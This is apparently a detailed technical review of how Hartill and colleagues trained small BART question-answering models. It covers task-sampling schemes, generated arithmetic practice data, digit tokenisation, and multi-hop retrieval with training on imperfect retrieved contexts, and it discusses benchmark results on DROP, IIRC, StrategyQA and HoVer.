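If a mixture contains one dataset with 100,000 questions and another with 1,000, drawing in proportion to size takes 99 per cent of the examples from the larger one. Raffel and colleagues tried reducing this imbalance with a temperature T, raising each share to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. With T = 2, which worked best in most cases, the shares become 91 and 9 per cent. Khashabi and colleagues instead drew equally from every dataset. MCTest has about 1,400 training questions and SQuAD 2.0 about 130,000, so each MCTest question came up roughly 90 times as often as each SQuAD 2.0 question.

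These schemes ignore how much the model has already learned. A task that it has mastered keeps using up examples, while one that it finds difficult gets no extra practice. Error-based sampling, which Hartill and colleagues took from earlier work by Gottumukkala and colleagues, addresses this by adjusting the shares after each check on the development questions. Yoran, Talmor and Berant (2021), in *Turning Tables*, give the rule as:

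share of a task = (ceiling − accuracy) ÷ (sum of the same difference over all tasks)

The ceiling is the best accuracy that the model could reach on the task. Nobody usually knows it in advance, and Yoran and colleagues set it to 100 per cent because a program had generated all their questions and answers. The difference is then simply the error rate. For three tasks at 99, 80 and 8 per cent accuracy, the rule gives:

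| Accuracy | Error | Share by error | Share under uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 18% | 33% |
| 8% | 92% | 81% | 33% |

This is a sensible use of training if the task at 8 per cent is hard but learnable, but if the model cannot learn it, four fifths of the training is wasted. The waste grows as the model improves on the other tasks. Once it reaches 95 per cent on the middle task, 94 per cent of the draws go to the unlearnable one.

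Yoran and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two tasks, linking two facts and adding numbers. When both tasks had correct answers, the model learned addition faster with error-based sampling than with uniform sampling. When the researchers replaced the answers to the fact-linking task with random words, error-based sampling drew most examples from that unsolvable task, and the model learned addition more slowly than with uniform sampling.

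Their own remedy, momentum sampling, sets each task's share by how much its accuracy has changed recently. Suppose accuracy on the three tasks in the table has changed by 0.2, 6 and 0 percentage points since an earlier check. The tasks would receive about 3, 97 and 0 per cent of the draws, apart from a small guaranteed minimum for each. When all tasks have stopped improving, the shares become equal.

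Hartill and colleagues chose a simpler solution for Stage 2, using error-based sampling only within Group 2. They sample uniformly within Group 1, which contains the tasks the model has already learned and the questions without context that it will never answer well. Group 1's 38 tasks share 20 per cent of all examples, so each receives about 0.5 per cent, however badly the model does on it.

Base's final accuracy without context was 8.0 per cent on TriviaQA and 5.4 per cent on Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions. At these accuracies, error-based sampling would have given the two tasks about 26 per cent of Group 1's draws, instead of the 5 per cent they received under uniform sampling. In Group 2, where error-based sampling does apply, the lowest final accuracy is 30.0 per cent, on NarrativeQA, a dataset about stories and films. At the final accuracies, NarrativeQA would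 receive 5.5 per cent of the group's draws, compared with 2.4 per cent under uniform sampling. Some of that extra practice is probably misdirected, because NarrativeQA's answers are free text and a good answer in different words counts as an error.

The protection does not extend to Stage 1, where Hartill and colleagues used error-based sampling for all 32 skill tasks. Accuracy on one type of database query was 36.2 per cent at the end of training. By the same calculation, that task would account for about 18 per cent of the draws among the 32 tasks.

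It is doubtful that the choice of sampling method matters much for the final model. *Single-dataset Experts for Multi-dataset Question Answering* (2021) reports an average F1 across six reading datasets of 81.4 with a version of Gottumukkala and colleagues' method and 81.6 with roughly equal sampling. Yoran and colleagues found small gains. After fine-tuning on DROP, their 220-million-parameter model scored 67.4 with uniform sampling, 67.7 with momentum sampling and 68.0 with error-based sampling. Without the generated tasks it scored 55.4, so adding those tasks made about 20 times as much difference as changing the sampling method. It is worth avoiding an obviously wasteful sampling method, but probably not worth making fine adjustments.

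### What the different kinds of task are for

Hartill and colleagues included the five sets of questions without context to teach the model what form an answer should take. They did not expect it to learn the facts. For example, "Could an aardvark use a knife and fork?" calls for yes or no, and a model can learn this even if it knows nothing about aardvarks. Base still did not always answer in the right form when given StrategyQA questions with retrieved text.

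Seven tasks train the model to pick out relevant evidence. Four use questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and three use claims from HoVer, FEVER and CREAK that the model must judge true or false. For each example, Hartill and colleagues combined passages containing the evidence with irrelevant ones until the input was as close as possible to 512 tokens without cutting off a sentence. They gave relevant and irrelevant passages similar lengths so that the model could not use length to tell them apart. They also randomly left out document titles 10% of the time.

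When the input contained the evidence, Base's accuracy rose from 8.0 to 63.9 per cent on TriviaQA and from 5.4 to 56.5 per cent on Natural Questions. These scores show how many more questions a 440-million-parameter model can answer by reading than by recall, but they do not test generalisation because the model had trained on both datasets.

Two further tasks teach the model to recognise when it cannot answer. Hartill and colleagues built them by taking examples with complete evidence, deleting at least one necessary sentence or paragraph, and changing the correct output to a fixed label meaning "no answer". One task combines HotpotQA, FEVER and HoVer, and the other uses MuSiQue. They supplement SQuAD 2.0, which already contains unanswerable questions. Because each altered example closely resembles an answerable one, the model cannot rely on the question's topic or style and has to check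 whether the evidence is complete.

High accuracy on these training tasks can be misleading. On MuSiQue questions split off from the training portion, Base got 88.0 per cent of answers exactly right, even with distractors in the input. On the official development portion, whose questions do not overlap with the training portion, its F1 was only 60.8, even though F1 is a more lenient measure and the input had gold paragraphs and no distractors. Familiar material in the first set probably accounts for much of the difference.

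The remaining Group 2 tasks draw on material such as school reading exams, news articles, everyday physical and social situations, logic puzzles from admission tests, and financial reports whose tables Hartill and colleagues converted into plain text.

### More tasks or more similar tasks

Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *ExT5* for training on many tasks. They collected 107 supervised tasks and studied how training on one family of tasks affected others. They found it difficult to choose an ideal set by hand, but simply adding more tasks improved the models considerably. Their final model, which combined the 107 tasks with self-supervised training, beat comparable T5 models, including on several tasks outside the collection.

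Khashabi and colleagues' experiments with pairs of datasets show why it is hard to choose training datasets by hand. A model trained only on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading exams, averaged 35.8 across seven multiple-choice datasets. Adding SQuAD, which has no answer options, raised the average to 39.5, so a dataset can help even if its format is different. Datasets with the same format can also have different effects. When SQuAD was added to NarrativeQA, the average on related datasets rose from 22.2 to 29.0, but adding NewsQA, which has the same format as SQuAD, lowered it to 21.5.

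The FLAN results raised the concern that a large mixture may exceed a small model's capacity. Hartill and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they also trained BART on only the original UnifiedQA datasets, which they count as 11 tasks. On those 11 tasks, Base was on average 1.6 points more accurate than this model, despite being trained on 68 other tasks as well. Its accuracy was an average of 4.2 points higher on the five sets of science questions and 0.5 points lower on the other six tasks. Base's mixture contains material closely related to the science questions, including another science dataset and copies of some of the questions with retrieved text. Base also trained for much longer, and several of the science sets are small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the results show no sign that 79 tasks were too many for a model with 440 million parameters.

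Results on unseen datasets also suggest that related tasks matter more than the number of tasks. Base scored 61.1 on CommonsenseQA without retrieved text, and the 770-million-parameter UnifiedQA scored 60.9 despite training on far fewer tasks. On DROP, Base scored 40.7 and UnifiedQA 24.6. Base's mixture contains dozens of tasks that involve numbers, while UnifiedQA's has none designed to involve numbers. The two models also process digits differently, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap. A larger mixture seems to help mainly because it is more likely to include a task that resembles the test in both the skill required and the form of the answer.

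Developers of newer small models apply similar ideas at a much larger scale and introduce task-like data earlier in training. Ben Allal and colleagues (2025) trained SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on about 11 trillion tokens in several stages. They mixed web text with mathematics, code and examples of following instructions, and adjusted the proportions by hand at each stage to address weaknesses the model had shown in the previous stage. This is error-based sampling guided by human judgement instead of a formula, and a person can notice when a task is not worth further practice. SmolLM2 outperformed other models of about its size, but those models also differed from it in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixture.

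For Qwen3 (2025), a model family that starts at 0.6 billion parameters, the developers also followed general pretraining with a stage that emphasised science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. They then trained the smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. Such methods create new ways for test questions to leak into training, because a question or a close paraphrase can appear in the synthetic examples or the larger model's answers.

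## Teaching arithmetic, counting and comparison

Most Stage 1 tasks in the Auckland training involve numbers or dates, because ordinary pretraining leaves small models poor at arithmetic and fine-tuning alone may not fix this. In *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) fine-tuned a generative model made from BERT, an older language model, on DROP's 77,409 training questions. The model scored only 49.3 F1, roughly 20 points below systems with built-in arithmetic.

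### What the model reads when it reads a number

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps frequent strings of characters whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces. It treats numbers the same way, so it might keep 1996 and 1949 whole but cut 10913 into 109 and 13.

Each piece is an arbitrary symbol to the model. Nothing in the symbols for 1949 and 1996 shows that the numbers differ by 47, so the model has to learn the value of every piece from examples. That value also depends on how many digits follow. The piece 109 stands for 10,900 in 10913, but it would stand for 109,000 before a three-digit piece.

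Digit tokenisation splits every number into single digits, so the model reads 1996 as 1, 9, 9, 6 and 1949 as 1, 9, 4, 9. It can then, in principle, subtract as children learn to at school:

1. 6 − 9 doesn't go, so borrow ten: 16 − 9 = 7.
2. The 9 in the tens column is now 8, and 8 − 4 = 4.
3. The remaining columns cancel, which leaves 47.

A model that subtracts numbers split into single digits has only 100 pairs of digits to learn, or 200 if each pair can come with or without a borrow. If the numbers were split into three-digit pieces, there would be 1,000 possible pieces and a million pairs. Even with single digits, the model has to infer from a 9's position whether it means nine or nine hundred. It also has to write its answer from the left, although borrowing starts at the right.

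Digit tokenisation clearly helps a network learn arithmetic, whether or not the network follows the school method. Geva and colleagues trained their model on generated arithmetic exercises. It got more than 96 per cent of them right with digit tokenisation, but did not learn them at all with ordinary word pieces.

Digit tokenisation still leaves some numbers easier for models than others. Hartill cites Razeghi and colleagues (2022), who found that models calculate more accurately with numbers that occur often in their pretraining text. The pattern held even after the researchers removed questions whose numbers and answer had appeared together in one document, so recall of the answer cannot fully explain it.

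### Four ways to generate practice material

Text that contains clear, correct calculations is scarce, but a program can generate any amount of it and compute the answers. Four projects did this in different ways. The Auckland mixture uses material from the first three, and the fourth came out too late to include.

Geva and colleagues trained **GenBERT** on two kinds of generated data. The first consists of a million bare expressions from six templates. One example is 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21, which equals −26025.14. For others, the answer is the largest of several numbers or the number of days between two dates. The second consists of 2.5 million questions on very short stories. A program generates the stories by filling 12 sentence patterns from a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words, and it tracks how many of each thing each character has. In one story, a commander recruits 1,949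 Polish families in Spain and a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families there. One question is how many more Japanese families there were than Polish ones, and the answer is 47.

After fine-tuning on DROP, GenBERT scored 72.3 with the generated data and 49.3 without it. The expressions alone brought the score to 68.2 and the stories alone to 67.8, so their benefits overlap a good deal, but each adds something. On SQuAD, whose questions involve little arithmetic, GenBERT matched the original BERT's score of 88.6, so the extra training didn't damage ordinary reading.

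**PReasM**, by Yoran and colleagues, uses a program that turns cells from Wikipedia tables into sentences and generates questions about them from templates for 16 skills. From a table of Chelsea's matches in the 1990–91 League Cup, it generates the question "Which Round had a higher Attendance: QF or QFR?" The context gives the attendance as 34,178 in the quarter-final (QF) and 33,861 in the replay (QFR), among irrelevant facts about other rounds, so the answer is QF. The program produced 4.8 million such questions. Because the tables cover subjects as varied as mining and pop music, the vocabulary is far wider than in GenBERT's stories.

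With this data, a 770-million-parameter T5 improved from 64.6 to 72.3 on DROP after fine-tuning. The score rose from 45.4 to 80.4 on a subset of questions about the time between two dates, but only from 92.1 to 95.1 on questions that require picking out a number.

**POET**, introduced in *Reasoning Like Program Executors* (Pi, Liu and colleagues, 2022), trains a model to imitate a computer program. The model receives a small table and a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and has to output what the database software would return. For the Chelsea table, the correct output for the query SELECT MAX(Attendance) would be 34,178. A simpler version uses only sums and differences of up to three variables, whose values the model has to look up in a list of up to 30.

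The practice material is code, but the benefit carries over to English once the model has trained on English questions. BART's score on DROP rose from 69.2 to 80.6 after fine-tuning. Its accuracy on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 12.4 to 33.5 per cent. On HotpotQA, which mostly requires joining facts, the gain was under one point. Hartill and colleagues list POET's DROP score as 82.2, but 80.6 is probably the better figure to use, since a separate re-run in *Reflection of Thought* (2022) gave 80.0.

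**TeaBReaC**, from the team that built MuSiQue, pairs real questions with invented texts. *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts* (2022) explains that most questions in existing multi-step datasets follow a few patterns, and that their texts often let a model skip steps. The researchers therefore started from questions that annotators had already broken down into steps, wrote artificial facts for each step, and made the mix of question patterns more even.

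The field-goal question from DROP illustrates the principle, here with a context that is not from the dataset. Suppose kicks A, B and D were field goals, and kicks B, D and E took place in the first quarter. The correct number of first-quarter field goals is 2, but a model that takes the shortcut of ignoring either the quarter or the type of kick gets 3.

| Practice material | Model | DROP F1 without it | DROP F1 with it |
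|---|---|---|---|
| GenBERT expressions and stories | BERT, base size | 49.3 | 72.3 |
| PReasM table questions | T5, 770 million | 64.6 | 72.3 |
| POET database queries | BART-Large | 69.2 | 80.6 |
| TeaBReaC, added to PReasM with digit tokenisation | T5, 770 million | 80.0 | 83.2 |

The last row starts at 80.0 because the TeaBReaC researchers retrained PReasM with digit tokenisation. That change alone seems to have raised the DROP score by nearly eight points, more than twice the gain from then adding TeaBReaC. But on IIRC with gold context, the retrained model scored 73.3, slightly below the 75.0 that Yoran and colleagues had reported without digit tokenisation. Different groups trained the two models, so a small difference means little, but the large gain seen on DROP does not appear on IIRC.

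Hartill and colleagues' models score 79.2 (Base) and 79.6 (Base+RATD) on DROP after fine-tuning. They come close to the specialised BART model, even though most of their Stage 2 training was on other things.

### How the Auckland models did on their own exercises

Hartill and colleagues rewrote GenBERT's expressions in the style of POET, so that 1 + 3 becomes x + y, followed by a list of values in which x is 1, y is 3 and an unused z is 0. The model has to look up the numbers before adding them, as it would in a passage. They also wrote two new tasks in which the model judges whether one number or date is greater than another, less than it, or between two others.

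By the end of training, Base+RATD was nearly perfect at comparison, scoring 100 per cent on the new task with numbers and 99.8 on the one with dates. It scored lower on counting, with 96.5 per cent on questions from tables and 80.2 on database queries. Its calculation scores varied widely, from 99.8 per cent on additions from tables to 78.6 on the expressions with variables and 52.7 on database queries that ask for a sum. The queries may involve longer or more awkward sums, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that had learned one general procedure for addition would probably score more evenly.

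### What each ingredient contributes on unseen questions

The fine-tuned results above come from models trained on tens of thousands of DROP questions. To find out which parts of the training recipe matter when DROP is unseen, Hartill and colleagues retrained Base+RATD with parts removed and tested each version on DROP without fine-tuning. They report F1 for all answers and for numeric answers. The last column is calculated from these two scores and the number of questions of each type.

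| Version | All answers | Numeric answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe, two stages | 40.0 | 25.4 | about 63 |
| One stage | 38.2 | 22.9 | about 62 |
| Two stages, no digit tokenisation | 34.7 | 16.6 | about 63 |
| One stage, no numerical training data | 29.0 | 11.2 | about 57 |

Without digit tokenisation, the score on numeric answers falls by almost nine points, while the score on other answers does not change. This is expected because digit tokenisation affects only how the model reads and writes numbers.

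The fair way to measure the effect of the numerical data is to compare the two one-stage models. Leaving the data out lowers the score on numeric answers from 22.9 to 11.2 and the score on other answers by about five points. Many DROP questions have answers that are not numbers. For instance, to say which of two galleries opened later, a model has to compare two years, but the answer is a name.

The gaps of about nine points or more are probably too large to be chance variation between training runs, but the 1.8-point gap between one and two stages is less certain to be real. Hartill and colleagues made these comparisons only on DROP, so the results don't show how much the same ingredients help on other unseen questions.

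### The skill that does not carry over

Even the full recipe gets only about a quarter of DROP's numeric answers right, and on IIRC the result is far worse.

| Numeric answers only (F1) | Questions | Base+RATD, unseen | After fine-tuning on that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 5,850 | 25.4 | 79.0 |
| IIRC, gold context | 277 | 2.9 | 67.4 |
| IIRC, retrieved context | 277 | 3.8 | 41.5 |

A score of 2.9 on 277 questions is equivalent to about eight right answers. The score is no higher with gold context than with retrieved text, so poor search cannot be the cause. The cause is also not a general inability to read these texts, because the model scores 59.8 on IIRC questions whose answer is a span of the gold context.

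Numeric answers make up 61 per cent of DROP (5,850 of 9,536), so this one weakness largely sets the overall score:

0.61 × 25.4 + 0.39 × 63.3 ≈ 40

Numeric answers account for roughly 33 of the 39.6 points that fine-tuning adds on DROP. If the model without fine-tuning matched the fine-tuned model on numeric answers and kept its present score on all other questions, its overall score would reach about 73. If it instead answered all the other questions perfectly but did no better on numeric ones, it would reach only about 54.

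The model scores 58.1 overall on IIRC with gold context, compared with 40.0 on DROP, but it does far worse on IIRC's numeric questions. The overall score partly hides this weakness because only 277 questions, 21 per cent of the test, have numeric answers. Those questions account for more than half of the 22 points gained by fine-tuning on IIRC.

### Two questions about age

Hartill and colleagues give two examples of numerical failures on IIRC, both with retrieved context. One question is how old the Grand Olympic Auditorium was when the band New Regime played a landmark concert there. The retrieved text gives the date of the concert, 13 April 1984, and the year the venue was built, 1924. The right answer is 60, but Base+RATD answered "1924".

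The model found only one of the two relevant numbers. It also gave a year where the question calls for an age, so it apparently did not identify what kind of number was needed. The older system that returned a painting's sale price instead of the difference made much the same mistake.

The other question is how old Giovanni Messe, an Italian general, was when the First World War started. According to the text, he was born on 10 December 1883 and the war started in 1914. The calculation has a small trap in it:

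1. 1914 − 1883 = 31.
2. Messe's birthday is in December, and the war began in the summer.
3. He had not yet turned 31, so he was 30.

The only clue to the month is in a passage about someone else, which says that Adolf Hitler was 25 in August 1914. Base+RATD answered 28, which is an age but not the correct one. It also doesn't match the 31 that plain subtraction would give or Hitler's age in the passage. The model seems to have identified the type of answer required but failed to calculate it. On its own exercises, it correctly calculated the time between dates in 95.1 per cent of the questions generated from tables and 82.7 per cent of the bare expressions.

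The examples show that a model can give a wrong number because it didn't calculate at all or because it calculated incorrectly, and these failures would need different remedies. Two chosen examples can't show how common each kind of failure is.

### Has the model learned arithmetic?

Hartill and colleagues conclude that the model can do the necessary computation but needs training examples in a sufficiently similar form before it will do so. Their evidence is the model's sharp improvement after fine-tuning, which is weak evidence on its own because fine-tuning might have taught the model arithmetic from scratch. IIRC has 10,839 training questions, and if about a fifth have numeric answers, as in the test portion, the model had some 2,300 numeric examples to learn from.

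Yoran and colleagues' results make this explanation much less likely. They fine-tuned two versions of the 770-million-parameter T5 on IIRC with gold context. The version without generated training data scored 10.9 on numeric answers, while the version with it scored 51.2. Both learned from the same IIRC questions, so those questions alone can't explain the higher score. The model must have learned something from the generated data that it could use in fine-tuning. T5 is a different model from BART, and Yoran and colleagues didn't use digit tokenisation, but neither difference is a reason to expect the opposite result for BART.

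It is less clear that what the models learn is arithmetic. In *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), BART learned to add, subtract and compare when the test examples came from the same distribution as the training examples, but did badly when they didn't. A model that had learned the rules should have done well on both. GenBERT shows a similar drop. It solved over 96 per cent of its own exercises, but between 22 and 28 per cent of the problems in three sets of unseen word problems that needed only addition and subtraction. It failed completely when a problem involved more than three numbers.

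The training data's resemblance to DROP may also explain part of the gap between the two datasets. According to *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021), Geva and colleagues designed their stories to be like DROP. The stories share its two main subjects, American football and history, and have similar vocabulary, operations and ranges of numbers. Since the Auckland mixture includes these stories, its score of 25.4 on DROP benefits from familiar subject matter as well as form. The 2.9 on IIRC may be closer to how the model would do on numerical questions in general. The companion study checks whether the gain on DROP comes from memorised items.

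Rare numbers are a poor explanation for the IIRC result, because ages and years are among the most common numbers in ordinary text. The answers in the two examples, 60 and 30, are common too.

Another possible explanation is that the model may have learned to say "no answer" whenever it finds nothing suitable to copy. The examples that teach it to say "no answer" have incomplete evidence, so the correct answer is often missing from the text, as a numerical result usually is. This habit would produce a high score on IIRC's unanswerable questions and a very low one on its numeric questions. Base+RATD shows this pattern with gold context, scoring 92.8 and 2.9. But with retrieved context it scores 2.6 and 3.8, so it rarely says "no answer" and still gets the numbers wrong. The habit might explain some of the errors with gold context, but it cannot be the main cause of the weakness. Hartill and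 colleagues do not report how often the model said "no answer" to numeric questions, which would show whether it had this habit.

The evidence best fits a middle position, in which generated practice gives the model partial, fragile abilities that further training can quickly build on, but that the model cannot reliably apply to a new kind of question. Fine-tuning the model on very few questions would show how partial these abilities are. If 50 questions from IIRC were enough to raise the score from 2.9 to somewhere near 67.4, the model must already have had nearly all of the skill and needed only to learn when to use it. If it needed thousands, it must have learned much of the skill during fine-tuning. In either case, its numerical answers to unseen questions are unreliable without that fine-tuning, so the difference hardly matters to someone who wants to use it on such questions.

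### Writing out the steps or using a calculator

Base and Base+RATD write only the final answer, so all intermediate work has to happen inside the network. A model could instead write out its steps, or write an expression or short program for other software to run. Using other software guarantees correct arithmetic, provided the model writes the right expression or program.

In Geva and colleagues' experiments, a small model with external calculation did better than GenBERT on two of the three sets of word problems and about equally well on the third. That model, MTMSN, is an earlier system also built on BERT. It chooses numbers from the text, and ordinary software adds or subtracts them. Both systems had trained on DROP but not on the word problems. MTMSN solved 32.2, 28.0 and 32.5 per cent of the three sets, and GenBERT solved 22.8, 28.3 and 22.3 per cent. MTMSN still failed on about two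 thirds of the problems. Its sums were always correct, so it must have chosen the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. The same limit would apply to the Auckland examples. A calculator would correctly subtract 1883 from 1914 to get 31, but the model would still have to take into account that Messe's birthday was in December.

A plain calculator also cannot handle questions where the calculation is only an intermediate step. Geva and colleagues give the example "Who threw 45 total yards for touchdowns?", which requires a system to add up each player's yards and then return a name. A program that can both look things up in the text and calculate avoids this problem. *A Neural-Symbolic Approach to Natural Language Understanding* (2022) describes a system that writes such programs for DROP. Only 0.1 per cent of the programs failed to produce a valid result, and the system outperformed the methods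 it was compared with on answers involving numbers and dates. These results are not evidence of transfer, because the system had trained on DROP questions.

Pi and colleagues noted in 2022 that prompting a model to reason step by step worked for very large models but not for smaller ones. Researchers have since trained models on the steps directly. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) reviews several such projects. One fine-tunes a model on records of what happens as a program runs, and another gives the model a scratchpad for tracking each variable's value. POET shows the model only the final result. Training on intermediate values should make a procedure easier to learn. These projects report better predictions of what code will do, but they do not test numerical questions about ordinary text.

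Having a program do the calculation has more support. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, concludes that this makes reasoning substantially more reliable, partly because software can check each step. It also reports signs that ordinary language models can outperform models specially trained for reasoning when they are closely integrated with a program that runs their code. The survey does not single out models below a billion parameters. For a model of BART's size, the results on word problems suggest that a calculator would remove one source of error but not the larger one, which is failing to recognise which calculation an unfamiliar question requires.

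## Finding evidence and training on imperfect contexts

When a question comes without a passage, the system has to find one. Hartill and colleagues built a search system that gathers evidence over several hops, then trained their answering model on the search results, both good and bad.

### Searching one hop at a time

Dense retrieval searches a collection by comparing meanings, whereas the older method looks for paragraphs that share words with the query. A neural network called the encoder turns the query and every paragraph into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. The search program then fetches the paragraphs whose vectors have the largest inner product with the query's vector. To get an inner product, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

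A single search rarely covers a chain of facts, because the second query depends on what the first one found. Xiong and colleagues (2021) therefore appended the first paragraph to the question and searched again, but their method stopped at two hops. The Auckland version allows any number and in practice uses up to four. Each hop works like this:

1. The encoder turns the query into a vector, and the program fetches the 150 closest paragraphs from Wikipedia.
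2. A second network, the reranker, reads each paragraph alongside the query. It scores the paragraph as a whole and every sentence in it, and the program averages the two scores.
3. The best sentences join the best ones from earlier hops in an evidence set of at most nine. A third network reads the whole set with the question and estimates whether it contains all the evidence needed. It also scores each sentence again, now in the company of the others.
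4. The program appends the paragraphs behind the top sentences (five at most) to the question, which gives the query for the next hop.

After the last hop, the program keeps the evidence set with the highest overall score. That set may come from an earlier hop, since extra hops sometimes make the set worse. The program then adds the sentences before and after each chosen sentence and puts the page title in front of the resulting fragment. Six or seven of these fragments fit into the answering model's input.

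The encoder learns from questions with known evidence. For each hop, training raises the probability of the right next paragraph:

P(d⁺ | q) = exp(d⁺ · q) ÷ Σ exp(d · q), summed over every d in D

Here q is the vector for the question plus the paragraphs found so far, and d⁺ is the vector for the paragraph that should come next. D is the set of candidate paragraphs for that training example, including the right one. The dot is the inner product, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every score positive and magnifies the differences between scores. Suppose three candidates have inner products of 5 for the right paragraph and 3 and 1 for the wrong ones. The exponentials are about 148, 20 and 3, so the right paragraph has a probability of 148 ÷ 171, or 0.87.

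The choice of wrong candidate paragraphs matters a lot, because the encoder learns little from telling apart paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as Belfast and photosynthesis. Most of the wrong paragraphs belong to other questions in the same training batch, but each question also has two that are meant to mislead. Where no dataset supplied these misleading paragraphs, Hartill and colleagues used the opening paragraph of a page that the right paragraph links to.

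The MuSiQue question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" shows why the query has to grow with each hop. On the first hop, the only useful name in the query is Giles, so the search should find the paragraph on his page that says he died in Belfast. The second query includes that paragraph, and the word "Belfast" leads to a page that places the city in Northern Ireland. The third hop can then find that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. A fourth hop is unnecessary and might add a paragraph on old Irish coins. If the evidence sets after each hop scored, say, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, the program would keep the third set. But if the first hop found a different Billy Giles, every later hop would search in the wrong place.

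### How well the search works

Hartill and colleagues tested the search by itself on HoVer, a set of claims that take two to four hops to check and come with labelled evidence sentences. They compared their system with Baleen (Khattab and colleagues, 2021), from which they had borrowed the idea of selecting sentences in two stages. Exact match here means that the system picked all the labelled sentences and no others, and F1 counts shared sentences instead of shared words.

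| System | Exact match, 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | All | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baleen | 47.3 | 37.7 | 33.3 | 39.2 | 81.5 |
| Auckland system with the older two-hop retriever | 64.6 | 39.3 | 14.8 | 40.1 | 71.4 |
| Auckland system with its own retriever | 66.7 | 45.4 | 27.5 | 46.8 | 75.8 |

Training the retriever on longer chains nearly doubled its four-hop score, from 14.8 to 27.5, but Baleen still scored higher, at 33.3. The four-hop gap is wider on F1, at 68.7 against Baleen's 80.0. The drop from two hops to four is also steeper than compounding errors would explain. If every hop succeeded independently and equally often, a two-hop score of 66.7 per cent would imply about 44 per cent over four hops.

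One possible reason is that the Auckland encoder compresses the question and everything found so far into one vector, while Baleen keeps a vector for every token. Hartill and colleagues did not test this, but they attribute Baleen's higher overall F1 and lower exact match to a difference in how the two systems rank sentences.

Both systems were trained on data that included HoVer, and the test used a smaller collection containing only the openings of Wikipedia articles, so the results are weak evidence of how often the search succeeds on unseen questions. The best evidence for unseen questions is the gap between answer scores with gold and retrieved context. On IIRC questions whose answer is a span of text, Base+RATD scores 59.8 with gold context and 48.9 with retrieved context, so imperfect search lowers the score by about 11 points.

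### Training on whatever the search returned

Irrelevant text is a problem even for large models. In *PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025), GPT-4o had an F1 of 58.3 on HotpotQA when it read all ten paragraphs supplied with each question, and 77.8 when it read only the gold evidence. On MuSiQue, with 20 paragraphs, the scores were 29.4 and 50.9. *PRISM* uses one prompt to make a large model discard distractors and another to make it recover anything useful that the first removed. This raised the all-paragraph scores to 67.0 on HotpotQA and 41.8 on MuSiQue.

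That remedy needs several calls to a large model for every question. Hartill and colleagues instead left the context messy and trained the small model to handle it. To build their retrieval-augmented training datasets (RATD), they took questions with known answers, ran each one through the search system, and attached whatever text came back. They kept the original answer as the correct output, even if the text contained only part of the evidence or none.

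One training question is "Do teenagers always rebel against their parents?" The search might return a sentence saying that adolescents who get on well with their parents take fewer risks, which makes "no" more plausible but doesn't settle the question. In most of the multi-hop material in the Base mixture, the answer follows strictly from the context, so Base's training included little weak evidence of this kind. In other RATD examples, the retrieved text is useless, and the model can do well only by ignoring it.

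The 14 datasets come from seven sets of questions, each in two versions, one with the full retrieved context and one with only the top four fragments. All seven sets were already in the Base mixture in some other form, so RATD adds no new questions.

| Test and context | Base | Base+RATD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, retrieved | 48.4 | 58.9 | +10.5 |
| ARC-DA, retrieved | 28.8 | 31.6 | +2.8 |
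| IIRC, retrieved | 23.8 | 25.5 | +1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, retrieved | 62.4 | 63.6 | +1.2 |
| StrategyQA, question only | 51.6 | 53.9 | +2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, question only | 61.1 | 64.0 | +2.9 |
| StrategyQA, gold paragraphs | 51.6 | 55.8 | +4.2 |
| ARC-DA, gold | 56.8 | 59.1 | +2.3 |
| StrategyQA, gold facts | 72.8 | 71.2 | −1.6 |
| IIRC, gold | 59.6 | 58.1 | −1.5 |
| DROP, own passage | 40.7 | 40.0 | −0.7 |

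All four scores with retrieved text rose, although the gain on CommonsenseQA is not statistically significant. The gain on StrategyQA shrinks to 3.9 points when the prompt asks for "yes" or "no". MuSiQue scores fell, which is related to memorised answers.

Base+RATD also improved when given only the question, gaining 2.3 points on StrategyQA and 2.9 on CommonsenseQA. On CommonsenseQA, that is more than it gained with retrieved text. Better weighing of partial evidence can't explain gains made without any evidence, so some of the improvement must have another source. It may be the extra practice on everyday yes/no questions, which make up a larger share of the new mixture. A fairer test would give a third model the same extra practice with clean contexts.

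The losses are small, and Hartill and colleagues consider them acceptable because they occur with gold contexts in forms that Base already handled well. In practice, systems are not given gold contexts. Their judgment seems right, but RATD still makes some results worse while improving others. The length of training was fixed, so every example with a messy context replaced one with a clean context.

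### Why the right paragraphs may not help

StrategyQA's gold paragraphs did not help Base, although annotators had chosen them as evidence. Short notes stating the facts raised Base's accuracy from 51.6 to 72.8 per cent.

According to Hartill and colleagues, the form of the context is the deciding factor. The notes resemble the short passages in some of the training datasets, such as BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which Base is about 85 per cent accurate. The RATD results offer some support. The model's score with gold paragraphs rose by 4.2 points after training on long, untidy contexts. It scored higher still with retrieved fragments, which are in the form it was trained on (58.9, against 55.8 with the gold paragraphs).

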